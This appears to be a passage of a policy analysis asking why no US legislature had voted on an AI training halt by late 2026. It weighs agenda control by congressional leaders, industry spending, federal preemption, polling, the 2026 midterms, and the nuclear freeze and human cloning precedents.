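The count for the FRONTIER Act comes from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the count for the data center bill comes from LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). Legisletter lists cosponsors of S. 2938 from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee.

These numbers don't show that members prefer transparency to a halt. Only six of the House's 435 members had sponsored the FRONTIER Act, while the data center moratorium, a far more drastic measure, had 15 sponsors. It is also normal for AI bills to have few cosponsors. Twelve of the bills in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, had between one and four cosponsors each, and several of them dealt with harmless matters such as job training and research prizes.

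The sponsors' party labels are more informative. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, and neither the training halt nor the House data center bill had a Republican sponsor. The FRONTIER Act had three, but even that alliance was hard to form. According to the think tank LawAI, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws before Trahan agreed. LawAI added that neither appeared to have their party's backing.

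### What the leaders say

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely decides what the House votes on, told CNN on September 13 that members should "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). He feared that China would pull ahead, and he wanted company leaders to meet with lawmakers to find the right balance. He also thought haste would produce a bad law, saying "It's got to be done right" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

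Two days later Johnson said the companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and that they should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). So he objects to compulsion, not to a slower pace as such.

President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also argued that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The following week, he said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Anyone who believes that will see a US halt as surrender unless China also stops and inspectors can confirm it.

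Republican leaders in the Senate talked more about the lack of time and agreement. Thune, the majority leader, was working with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on an AI bill he considered the right approach, but he wasn't sure it would gain support. Roll Call reported that his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". By the end of September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz, who was working on the same bill, said his committee could not take it up before the election because the parties had not agreed. He said he was "frustrated by that". The bill builds on an earlier one about innovation and accountability, and nothing known about it suggests it would limit training.

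Leading Democrats wanted more regulation than Republicans did, but they did not want a halt. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Rep. Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

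Sanders and Casar also couldn't count on everyone who campaigns for AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right", according to Roll Call. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so his refusal to endorse the ban doesn't mean he opposes all restraint. Amy Kremer, a prominent Republican critic of data center expansion, likewise asked for guardrails that would not let China win.

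Cappelletti reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

### Why a legislator might vote no

A legislator could take such warnings seriously and still think a halt would make matters worse. Suppose the best American developer is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the United States stops alone for a year and China continues at its old pace, the Chinese developer finishes the year three months ahead. Whether that makes the world safer depends on which developer is more careful, and on whether the Chinese one would also slow down once it had nobody to copy.

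Sanders's answer is a treaty. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear agreement with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and that the United States could do the same now. An opponent might reply that Reagan did not give up American missiles before the talks began. A country that has already paused AI training has less to offer in negotiations, though its promise to maintain the pause may be more believable.

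Lost benefits are another reason. Even Casar mentioned medical breakthroughs when he stressed that his bill would not pause all AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a two-year halt delays medical advances that would save a million lives a year, so two million more people die. In a world of eight billion people, the halt would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 2 million / 8 billion, or 0.025 percentage points.

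Even if the chance of extinction is near 10%, the case for the halt depends on how much the halt would lower it. If the halt mainly moved frontier training to less careful developers, the danger would rise and the two million lives would be lost as well. Someone who greatly fears AI may therefore have as much reason to vote no as someone who doesn't fear it at all.

It is also unclear what Congress knows well enough to put into law. Sen. Thom Tillis, a Republican who disagreed with Trump's talk of a hoax, wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, after which Congress could make some of the rules binding. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte asked for rules that keep pace "without undermining American innovation". Letting industry practice develop before writing laws is attractive when there is no agreed definition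 of superintelligence.

Practices that companies develop voluntarily may never include slowing down, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Casar objected that no other industry gets to choose its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

### Keeping a question from being asked

The agenda-control explanation draws on *Two Faces of Power* (1962), in which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by asking who won open disputes. Robert Dahl, for example, had recently studied New Haven, Connecticut, by tracing whose proposals succeeded in a set of important local decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a group may also use its power to stop a threatening question from becoming a dispute. They later called the result a non-decision.

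"Two Faces of Power" describes a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent when the time comes. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to stand alone, or know that his proposal would be shelved. The minutes would be the same in each case. A member of Congress who considers sponsoring a compute cap and drops the idea could have any of these reasons, and only the expectation of standing alone reflects a lack of support.

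Critics objected that anyone can claim to have found a non-decision, since by definition it leaves little trace. Matthew Crenson tried to answer them in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962, although the company had done little to fight such a law openly. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had kept air pollution off the agenda.

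The same approach for AI would compare similar legislatures with different gatekeepers. New Hampshire's House comes closest to having none because it votes on every bill, yet no proposal for a training halt has come to light there. That is some evidence against the gatekeeper explanation, but legislators in a state without a major AI company may not have seen the point of filing such a bill.

### How a majority party blocks a bill that would pass

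Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins made the idea more precise in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), a study of the US House. They distinguish positive agenda control, the power to bring a bill to the floor, from negative agenda control, the power to keep it off. They argue that the majority party's leaders use negative control to block bills that most of their party opposes, even when the House would pass them.

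Suppose AI policy is measured on a scale from 0, no restraint on developers, to 10, a permanent training halt. Suppose also that current federal law is at 1, the middle member of the majority party wants 2, and the middle member of the whole House wants 4. If leaders let an AI bill onto the floor and members can amend it freely, the House will end up at 4, because 4 beats any other number in a majority vote.

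The middle member of the majority party is one step from current law and two steps from the expected result, so this member prefers no bill. Leaders who serve their party will block the bill, even though more than half of the House wants a stricter law. If *M* is the party's preferred level and *F* the House's, with *M* below *F*, the party prefers to block whenever current law lies between 2*M* − *F* and *F*. Here that range is 0 to 4.

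Cox and McCubbins tested their theory by counting how often a bill passed even though most of the majority party voted against it. Over more than a century of final votes, this happened only a few percent of the time. Keith Krehbiel and other critics objected that the rate might be low even if the majority party blocked no bills, because that party contains more than half of the members and usually includes those in the middle.

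Roll calls are therefore a selected sample of members' views. Many measures even pass without one. Joshua Clinton and John Lapinski found in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress* (2008) that more important laws were more likely to get a recorded vote. In the European Parliament, where party groups can request roll calls, Clifford Carrubba and colleagues found in *Off the Record* (2006) that recorded votes were not typical of all votes. Bills that never reach the floor are even harder to study because roll-call records contain no votes on them.

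### The gates in Congress

Both the FRONTIER Act and the House data center bill went to two committees, whose chairs could keep them from reaching the floor through the ordinary process by not acting on them. Speaker Johnson also strongly influences the calendar. In mid-September, a group of House Democrats asked him to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards, delaying a recess that would last until early November, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). They granted that members might disagree about the form of regulation, but not about "the imperative for Congress to act".

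House members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it. Few petitions succeed, partly because members of the majority party have to defy their own leaders in public. There is no known discharge petition for a training halt.

A Senate minority has more ways to prevent a vote. One senator can defeat a unanimous consent request, as Paul and Cruz did in September, whereas blocking a bill in ordinary debate takes 41. If each of the 99 senators other than the sponsor had a 2% chance of objecting to a bill, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%.

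If the president opposes a halt, a simple majority in both chambers would not be enough to enact one. Overriding his veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Leaders may see little reason to use floor time and expose their members to attack for a bill that the president will veto.

Control of the agenda holds back milder bills as well. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the session after them. He thought only his own idea, a kill switch controlled by the companies, could succeed soon. If he was right, a training halt would not have received a vote in 2026, no matter how many members supported it.

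Senators sometimes get a vote that leaders would rather avoid. During debate on some budget bills, they can force votes on dozens of amendments. This is how the Senate came to vote 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which concerned state authority rather than training. A supporter of a training halt could try the same route, though rules against provisions unrelated to the budget might block the amendment.

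### Industry money

Political spending can affect what members want and what leaders schedule. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As a super PAC, it may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress.

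A campaign against one legislator may frighten many others. If members expect that sponsoring a compute cap would bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, the cap may never get a sponsor, and the public record will contain no sign that money played a part. Crenson believed he had found something similar in Gary.

But some of the money supports AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor them. No fund of that size for a training halt is known. The big super PACs also appeared too late to explain why the stronger bills in California and New York, which the legislatures passed in 2024 and June 2025, contained no cap. Ordinary lobbying may still have affected how strict the drafts were.

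If industry advertising makes a member afraid to vote for a halt, that member would vote no on the floor. The lack of support would then be real, even though industry spending caused it. The spending is a form of agenda control only if it persuades leaders to hold back a bill that would pass.

### Federal pressure on the states

State legislatures have their own gatekeepers, and the federal government could also block state laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That includes training, so states could not have enforced a training halt while the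 law was in effect. DLA Piper thought the bill might also preempt existing state laws on frontier developers.

A state release license would have had a better chance, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft did not preempt state laws on the use or deployment of models. At the federal level, the draft offered only voluntary standards in some areas. Even so, the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

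The FRONTIER Act, which the same six House members introduced in July, would also preempt state laws. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a bill-tracking site, it would override those that put new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A ban on training is none of these, so it is less clear whether the act would override one. In September, Roll Call still described the two lawmakers' measure as preempting state laws on AI development for three years.

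No such preemption was in force as of early December 2026. Even if Congress enacted it, a state legislature could still hold a vote, but the vote would have little effect, which may be enough to discourage a sponsor.

The administration has also tried to influence the states without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered his science office to recommend a federal law that would override state laws that conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that he also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah and threatened to withhold federal broadband money.

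The broadband threat helped persuade Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state politics. This is better evidence of a non-decision than most because it connects a specific threat to a reported effect on a particular group of legislators. But there is no sign that Virginia was about to limit training. MultiState also found that the number of state AI bills kept increasing despite the pressure, and that the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the state laws it objected to.

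### How far the missing vote should change anyone's mind

The absence of a vote reveals less about a chamber's support for a training halt when gatekeepers are strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts by giving a 20% chance that a majority of the chamber favors a halt. With strong gatekeepers, the chance of no vote is 90% if the majority favors a halt and 98% if it opposes one, as in the earlier example. With weak gatekeepers, a majority that wants a halt usually gets its vote, so the 90% falls to 30%.

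| | Majority favors a halt | Majority opposes a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Strong gatekeepers: starting probability × chance of no vote | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180 | 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 |
| Weak gatekeepers: starting probability × chance of no vote | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 | 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 |

The new probability that a majority favors a halt is its share of the total:

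Strong gatekeepers: 0.180 / (0.180 + 0.784) ≈ 19%

Weak gatekeepers: 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.784) ≈ 7%

If gatekeepers have strong control of the agenda, the missing vote is almost no evidence about whether a majority wants a halt. It would lower the probability of such a majority from 20% to 10% only if that majority would get its vote about 56% of the time. Congress votes on AI bills far less often than that, judging by the eleven that had cleared committee and were still waiting in September.

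The number of public backers may be stronger evidence than the missing vote, because leaders can block a vote more easily than they can stop members from endorsing a bill. Suppose the observer would expect so few backers 10% of the time if a majority favored a halt, and 60% of the time if a majority opposed it. Combined with the missing vote under strong gatekeepers, this lowers the probability that a majority favors a halt from 19% to about 4%. If the 10% should be 40% because members who would vote yes often keep quiet, the probability falls only to about 13%. The 40% figure seems more reasonable, since even harmless AI bills attract few sponsors.

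### Whether gatekeepers speak for their members

People who doubt that a halt has support can reasonably answer the charge of gatekeeping by pointing out that leaders usually block what their members want them to block. House Republicans elect Johnson, and the House can remove a Speaker, as it did with Kevin McCarthy in 2023. In Cox and McCubbins' theory, too, leaders use negative agenda control on behalf of their party. A Speaker who announces that there will be no moratorium may be sparing his members a vote on a measure that most of them would oppose anyway.

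This answer only partly works, because the majority party is not the whole chamber. Suppose a House has 220 members in the majority party and 215 in the minority. If all 215 and another 100 from the majority party want a bill, it has 315 votes, or 72% of the House. The other 120 members of the majority party oppose it, and because they are most of the party, a Speaker who represents the party has reason to keep the bill off the floor, even though they make up only 28% of the House.

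Nothing suggests that a training halt has 72% support, or even majority support among Democrats. But many members may not have a settled view. Several senators said that AI regulation had not come up in any depth at the Republicans' policy lunch on September 15, two days after Johnson went on television and rejected a moratorium. Lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found a broader willingness to regulate AI development but no quick path to doing so. Members have little reason to study a bill that they will never vote on, so agenda control may keep members from forming opinions as well as keep existing opinions off the record.

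The weakest point in the agenda-control explanation is the lack of attempts, since even Sanders and Casar may never have filed their bill. One could reply, following Bachrach and Baratz, that sponsors hold back because they expect to lose. But then both a blocked bill and an unwritten one would support the theory, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against it. The explanation would be more convincing if a legislator said he had dropped a halt proposal because a committee chair had promised to kill it.

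In the states that passed frontier AI laws, lack of support, or at least lack of interest, seems to explain the missing vote better. Leaders in California and New York let bans on dangerous releases reach the floor despite industry opposition, so they were not protecting developers from every serious restriction. They do not seem to have received a proposal for a binding halt. In Congress, control of the agenda would have been enough to prevent a vote in 2026 even if a halt had support, and the leaders' statements suggest that it did not.

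A better test begins in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and gain control of the committee chairs and the calendar. If Republican leaders were the main obstacle, a training halt or a compute cap should then at least get a hearing. The prospect of a Trump veto will still be a reason not to pursue either, and Jeffries' praise for Trahan's work suggests that audits and transparency would come first. But if Sanders and his allies file a halt bill and it attracts few sponsors under Democratic leaders, it will be much harder to blame the missing vote on control of the agenda.

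## Evidence from polls, the 2026 election and earlier technology moratoria

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but very few name it as the issue that decides their vote. This fits both explanations for why no legislature has voted on a training halt. Leaders may be keeping a popular question off the floor, or members may be ignoring a preference that voters hold only weakly.

### What the polls asked

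AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% chose "too slow", and 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

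AP-NORC also asked how important certain goals should be to the government. About eight in ten adults put keeping AI under human control in the top two categories of importance, and slightly less than half put competing with China there. Speaker Johnson's main argument against a moratorium, that China would pull ahead, therefore appealed to a concern the public ranks fairly low.

Polls with other wordings give different numbers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters said AI was moving too fast, 14 points lower than the share in the AP-NORC poll of all adults. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Majorities are largest when respondents have to weigh two goals against each other, as in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online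 survey of likely voters, and a Fox News poll from before 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety, innovation or not sure | 76%, 12%, 11% |
| Fox News, before 2026 | Voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |

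The Fox News result suggests that mentioning China doesn't by itself turn people against caution. But "careful" is an easy answer to choose, and even Johnson could have chosen it, since he wanted Congress to take its time and get the law right. A harder test would be to ask voters whether they support a halt that might let China take the lead. Voters in the Fox News poll also disagreed about who should oversee AI. The technology industry was chosen by 28%, state governments by 26%, Congress by 24% and the president by 11%, so even a voter who wants caution may not want Congress to be in charge of it.

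None of these questions was about a law against training. In spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, pollsters did ask about a pause. About 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in a YouGov survey. A few weeks later, Rethink Priorities, a research group, found only about 51% in favor, using a question with a neutral option. The 18-point gap on nearly the same proposal suggests many people had no firm opinion.

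The newest poll, from the AI policy publication Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, Hashim and colleagues wrote on December 4. A president could do that by negotiating with China or pressuring the companies, so a voter could agree without wanting Congress to ban anything.

Given these polls, voter support for the current pace of AI development probably doesn't explain why legislators avoid the subject. But the polls don't show that a majority wants a training halt.

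### How much voters care

AI ranks very low when pollsters let people name any issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers as most important to their vote. That tied for 19th place, while the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% considered AI the most important problem facing the country.

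The numbers are much higher when the question mentions AI. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% consider it at least important for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranks AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

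The open-ended question is probably the better guide for a legislator deciding whether to risk supporting a halt, because it shows who might vote on AI alone. Even a small group of these voters can matter, since the margin would change by six points if 3% of voters switched from one candidate to the other. If only 0.5% switched, it would change by one point, which few incumbents would notice.

Campaigns did spend money on AI. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. In almost half of the key House races, the party's campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centers, focusing on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data center developers. One Montana ad, apparently an exception, featured AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

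### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to the early count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

Voters in ten states also decided directly on 41 data center measures, and about two dozen that would restrict or block construction appeared to have passed, according to Curi (2026) in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising to keep a moratorium on data center construction until the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Amy Acton, who had called for a "conditional moratorium", won in Ohio.

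Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that two Republican nominees, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Stacy Garrity in Pennsylvania, had also endorsed pauses. Support for pauses therefore didn't divide neatly by party, and Hinojosa and Acton may have won mainly because it was a good year for Democrats.

No candidate is known to have made a halt to AI training a main promise, so the election can't show whether such a promise wins or loses votes. Curi describes two winners, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota, as AI safety advocates, but that label covers positions ranging from audits to a ban.

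David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that the voters want a pause on AI itself, an option the ballot didn't give them. He may be partly right, since many of them think AI is moving too fast. But Hinojosa's conditions for lifting her moratorium, like Warnock's in Georgia, all concern local side effects.

The strength of the evidence that voters punished friends of the industry also depends on how common those friends were in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records as AI "boosters". If half of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 7 or 8 among the 15, so 13 would be striking. If 80% were, we would expect 12, and the result would be almost no evidence that voters punished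 them.

The election results are more informative about campaign spending. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the industry's super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans they backed lost. The losing senator in South Carolina had taken $4.5 million in AI money, and her opponent ran ads attacking her over data centers. Hiscott and Hendrycks found that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favor regulation, won all six races in which it spent, but they consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Groups often back candidates who were going to win anyway. Still, legislators who kept quiet about AI for fear of attack ads now have less reason to.

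### What the incoming majority has promised

As of early December 2026, no incoming leader or likely committee chair appears to have promised a vote on a training halt. Democrats have promised hearings instead. According to Hashim and colleagues, Casar said before the election that Democrats would bring AI company heads before Congress if the party won the House.

The prospects are better for a halt to data center construction. By seniority, Pallone would normally become chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee and McGovern chair of the Rules Committee, and both have called for a national moratorium. Cantwell, who wants federal standards and independent testing, would normally take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz.

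Few prominent Democrats seem ready to go further. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders' call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, hardly any criticized it, and about half did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, said, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

Opinions may still change quickly. When Sanders first called for a data center moratorium in late 2025, most of the Democrats reporters asked rejected it. Less than a year later, candidates in both parties were proposing state-level pauses. After the midterms, at least one congresswoman called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

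The first vote in the new Congress to meet the strict test may well be on the SAFE AI Act, because it has a Republican backer and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Members could vote for it as a safety bill without using the word "pause".

### Why a change of gatekeepers is a useful test

Members and the gatekeepers who control the agenda usually stay in place together, so nobody can separate their effects. In January 2027, the gatekeepers will change much more than the membership. Every committee will have a new chair from the other party, but if about 30 House seats changed parties, that is only 7% of the chamber. If a training halt stalled in 2026 and reached the floor in 2027, that would suggest that the gatekeepers were the main obstacle.

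The most informative supporters of a halt would be members who also served in the old Congress, because they could have endorsed one in 2026 without anyone's permission. If they endorse it only once their own party runs the committees, that suggests they had been waiting for a realistic chance. Support from newly elected members would suggest that the election changed what members want.

The test could be unreliable because AI will have changed by mid-2027, a serious accident could persuade members who previously opposed a halt to support one, and the threat of a Trump veto will remain.

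A larger problem is that replacing Republicans with Democrats matters only where the two parties disagree. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found the party averages close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The change in control is therefore a good test of whether Republican leaders were holding back a data center moratorium. It is a weaker test for a training halt, because the new chairs may be no more likely to support one than the old chairs were.

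### The nuclear freeze

Congress has voted on stopping a technology before. In April 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local governments and churches took it up, and Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on March 10, 1982. That June, a disarmament rally in New York drew between several hundred thousand and a million people.

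On August 5, less than five months after the resolution appeared, the House voted 204–202 to replace the freeze with a text supporting President Reagan's approach to arms talks.

In the November 1982 midterms, Democrats gained 26 House seats, and voters approved nuclear freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot. On May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution 278–149. Democrats had controlled the House throughout, so a change in party control cannot explain the shift. The new seats alone cannot explain it either, because the freeze gained 76 votes. Many returning members probably changed their minds, or found the new text easier to accept after weeks of amendments.

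The nuclear freeze got a vote in the Senate even though Republicans controlled the chamber. In October 1983 its supporters offered it as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit, and the Senate voted 58–40 to set it aside.

The resolution would not have bound anyone. It asked the president to negotiate a mutual, verifiable freeze, and Reagan opposed it. On May 24, 1983, twenty days after passing it, the House voted 239–186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Since only 149 members had opposed the freeze, at least 80 or so must have voted for both, so legislators can evidently support an advisory text and still fund the weapon.

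### The cloning bans

The push for a ban on human cloning began in February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Members of Congress filed bills within weeks. California's legislature passed a five-year ban on cloning human beings that year, so a state can enact a binding moratorium on a new technology quickly.

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, said he intended to clone a person. Senate Republicans tried to pass a ban quickly, but their motion to end debate failed on February 11, with 42 votes for and 54 against. It needed 60. Scientists and patient groups had warned that the bill would also stop medical research on cloned embryos.

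The House first voted on human cloning in July 2001, after two fertility doctors and a company founded by a religious sect had announced plans to clone babies. It rejected a narrower ban that would have allowed cloning for research, 249–178. It then voted 265–162 to ban all human cloning, with prison terms of up to ten years. In February 2003, two months after the sect's company claimed without proof that a cloned baby had been born, the House passed a similar ban, 241–155.

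The Senate never passed a ban, so neither bill became law. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2002, and the ban did not get a vote. Even after Republicans took control in January 2003 under Bill Frist, who favored a full ban, it did not get a vote, because supporters were short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on whether to ban the research as well.

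### How far the comparison carries over to AI

| | Nuclear freeze | Human cloning ban | AI training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that started the push | Forsberg's call, April 1980 | Dolly, February 1997 | Open letter, March 2023 |
| Proposal in Congress | March 1982 | Within weeks | Announced September 2026 |
| First floor vote | August 1982, in the House | February 1998, in the Senate | None as of early December 2026 |
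| Time from event to vote | 28 months | 12 months | 44 months so far |
| Largest House majority | 278–149 | 265–162 | No vote |
| Would it bind anyone? | No | Yes, but it never became law | Yes |

By this count, a vote on AI is late, but most of the delay came before any member of Congress had announced a bill for gatekeepers to block. Less time has passed since September 2026 than the freeze resolution took to reach a vote, and Congress spent much of that time away campaigning. If there is still no vote by the summer of 2027, timing will be a less plausible explanation.

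Both earlier measures were also easier to vote for. Members risked little by voting for the freeze because it was advisory. It also applied to the Soviet Union, so supporters could answer the objection that a rival would pull ahead. The cloning ban was binding, but no company was earning money from cloned people. A training halt would bind some of the most valuable companies in the world, and Sanders and Casar's version would take effect whether or not China also halted. Large majorities for the freeze and the cloning ban are therefore poor evidence that a training halt would pass.

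These precedents suggest what kind of AI measure could get a vote first. A resolution asking the president to negotiate a mutual, verifiable slowdown with China would resemble the freeze, and members could support it without stopping any training runs. A binding ban might run into the same trouble as the cloning bills, since members who would outlaw superintelligence may disagree about whether to stop research that leads toward it.

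The debt-limit amendment of 1983 is the strongest precedent against blaming legislative gatekeepers for the lack of a vote. Supporters of the nuclear freeze used it to get 40 senators on record in a chamber that their opponents controlled. This would be harder now because Senate leaders often use up the available amendment slots to prevent such votes, but no senator is known to have tried it with a training halt.

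## Whether transparency laws lead to restraint or replace it

Hundreds of state legislators have voted for transparency laws, but none is known to have cast a floor vote on a training halt. Some supporters of these laws see them as preparation for stronger ones, and if they are right, a vote on a halt may only be delayed. Critics worry that a mild law will satisfy the demand for action or stop states from going further, in which case each new transparency law makes a halt less likely.

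### The argument that disclosure is a first step

A government that wants to cap training must decide which models the cap covers, find out who trains them, and hire people who understand the technology. A transparency law gets some of this done early. Incident reports may also persuade legislators who doubt there is much danger.

After vetoing S.B. 1047, Newsom asked for the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They argued that governments knew too little about what AI companies were doing, and they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also stressed that early policy choices shape what is possible later. But they did not describe a training halt as the next stage, so the report supports gathering evidence first more than it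 supports restraint afterward.

State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53, the transparency law that followed the report. He moved from the stronger bill to the weaker one, probably because the governor had shown what he would not sign. He may well propose stronger legislation later, but S.B. 53 does not commit anyone to doing so.

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act describe it as a first step. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called it "a very promising first step" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Lori Trahan's office. He thought passing such a bill would still be "a pretty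 heavy lift".

Events in the states give this view some support. Illinois went beyond California's requirements by adding a yearly outside audit, and New York's Andrew Gounardes proposed third-party checks within two months of the governor signing a weakened version of his bill. But both were steps toward better information rather than a limit on training.

### The argument that disclosure is a substitute

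A legislator who has voted for an AI safety law can tell worried voters that he has acted. Companies that have already paid to comply with the law can argue that a stricter one would be confusing or unnecessary. A federal law can also forbid states from passing anything stricter.

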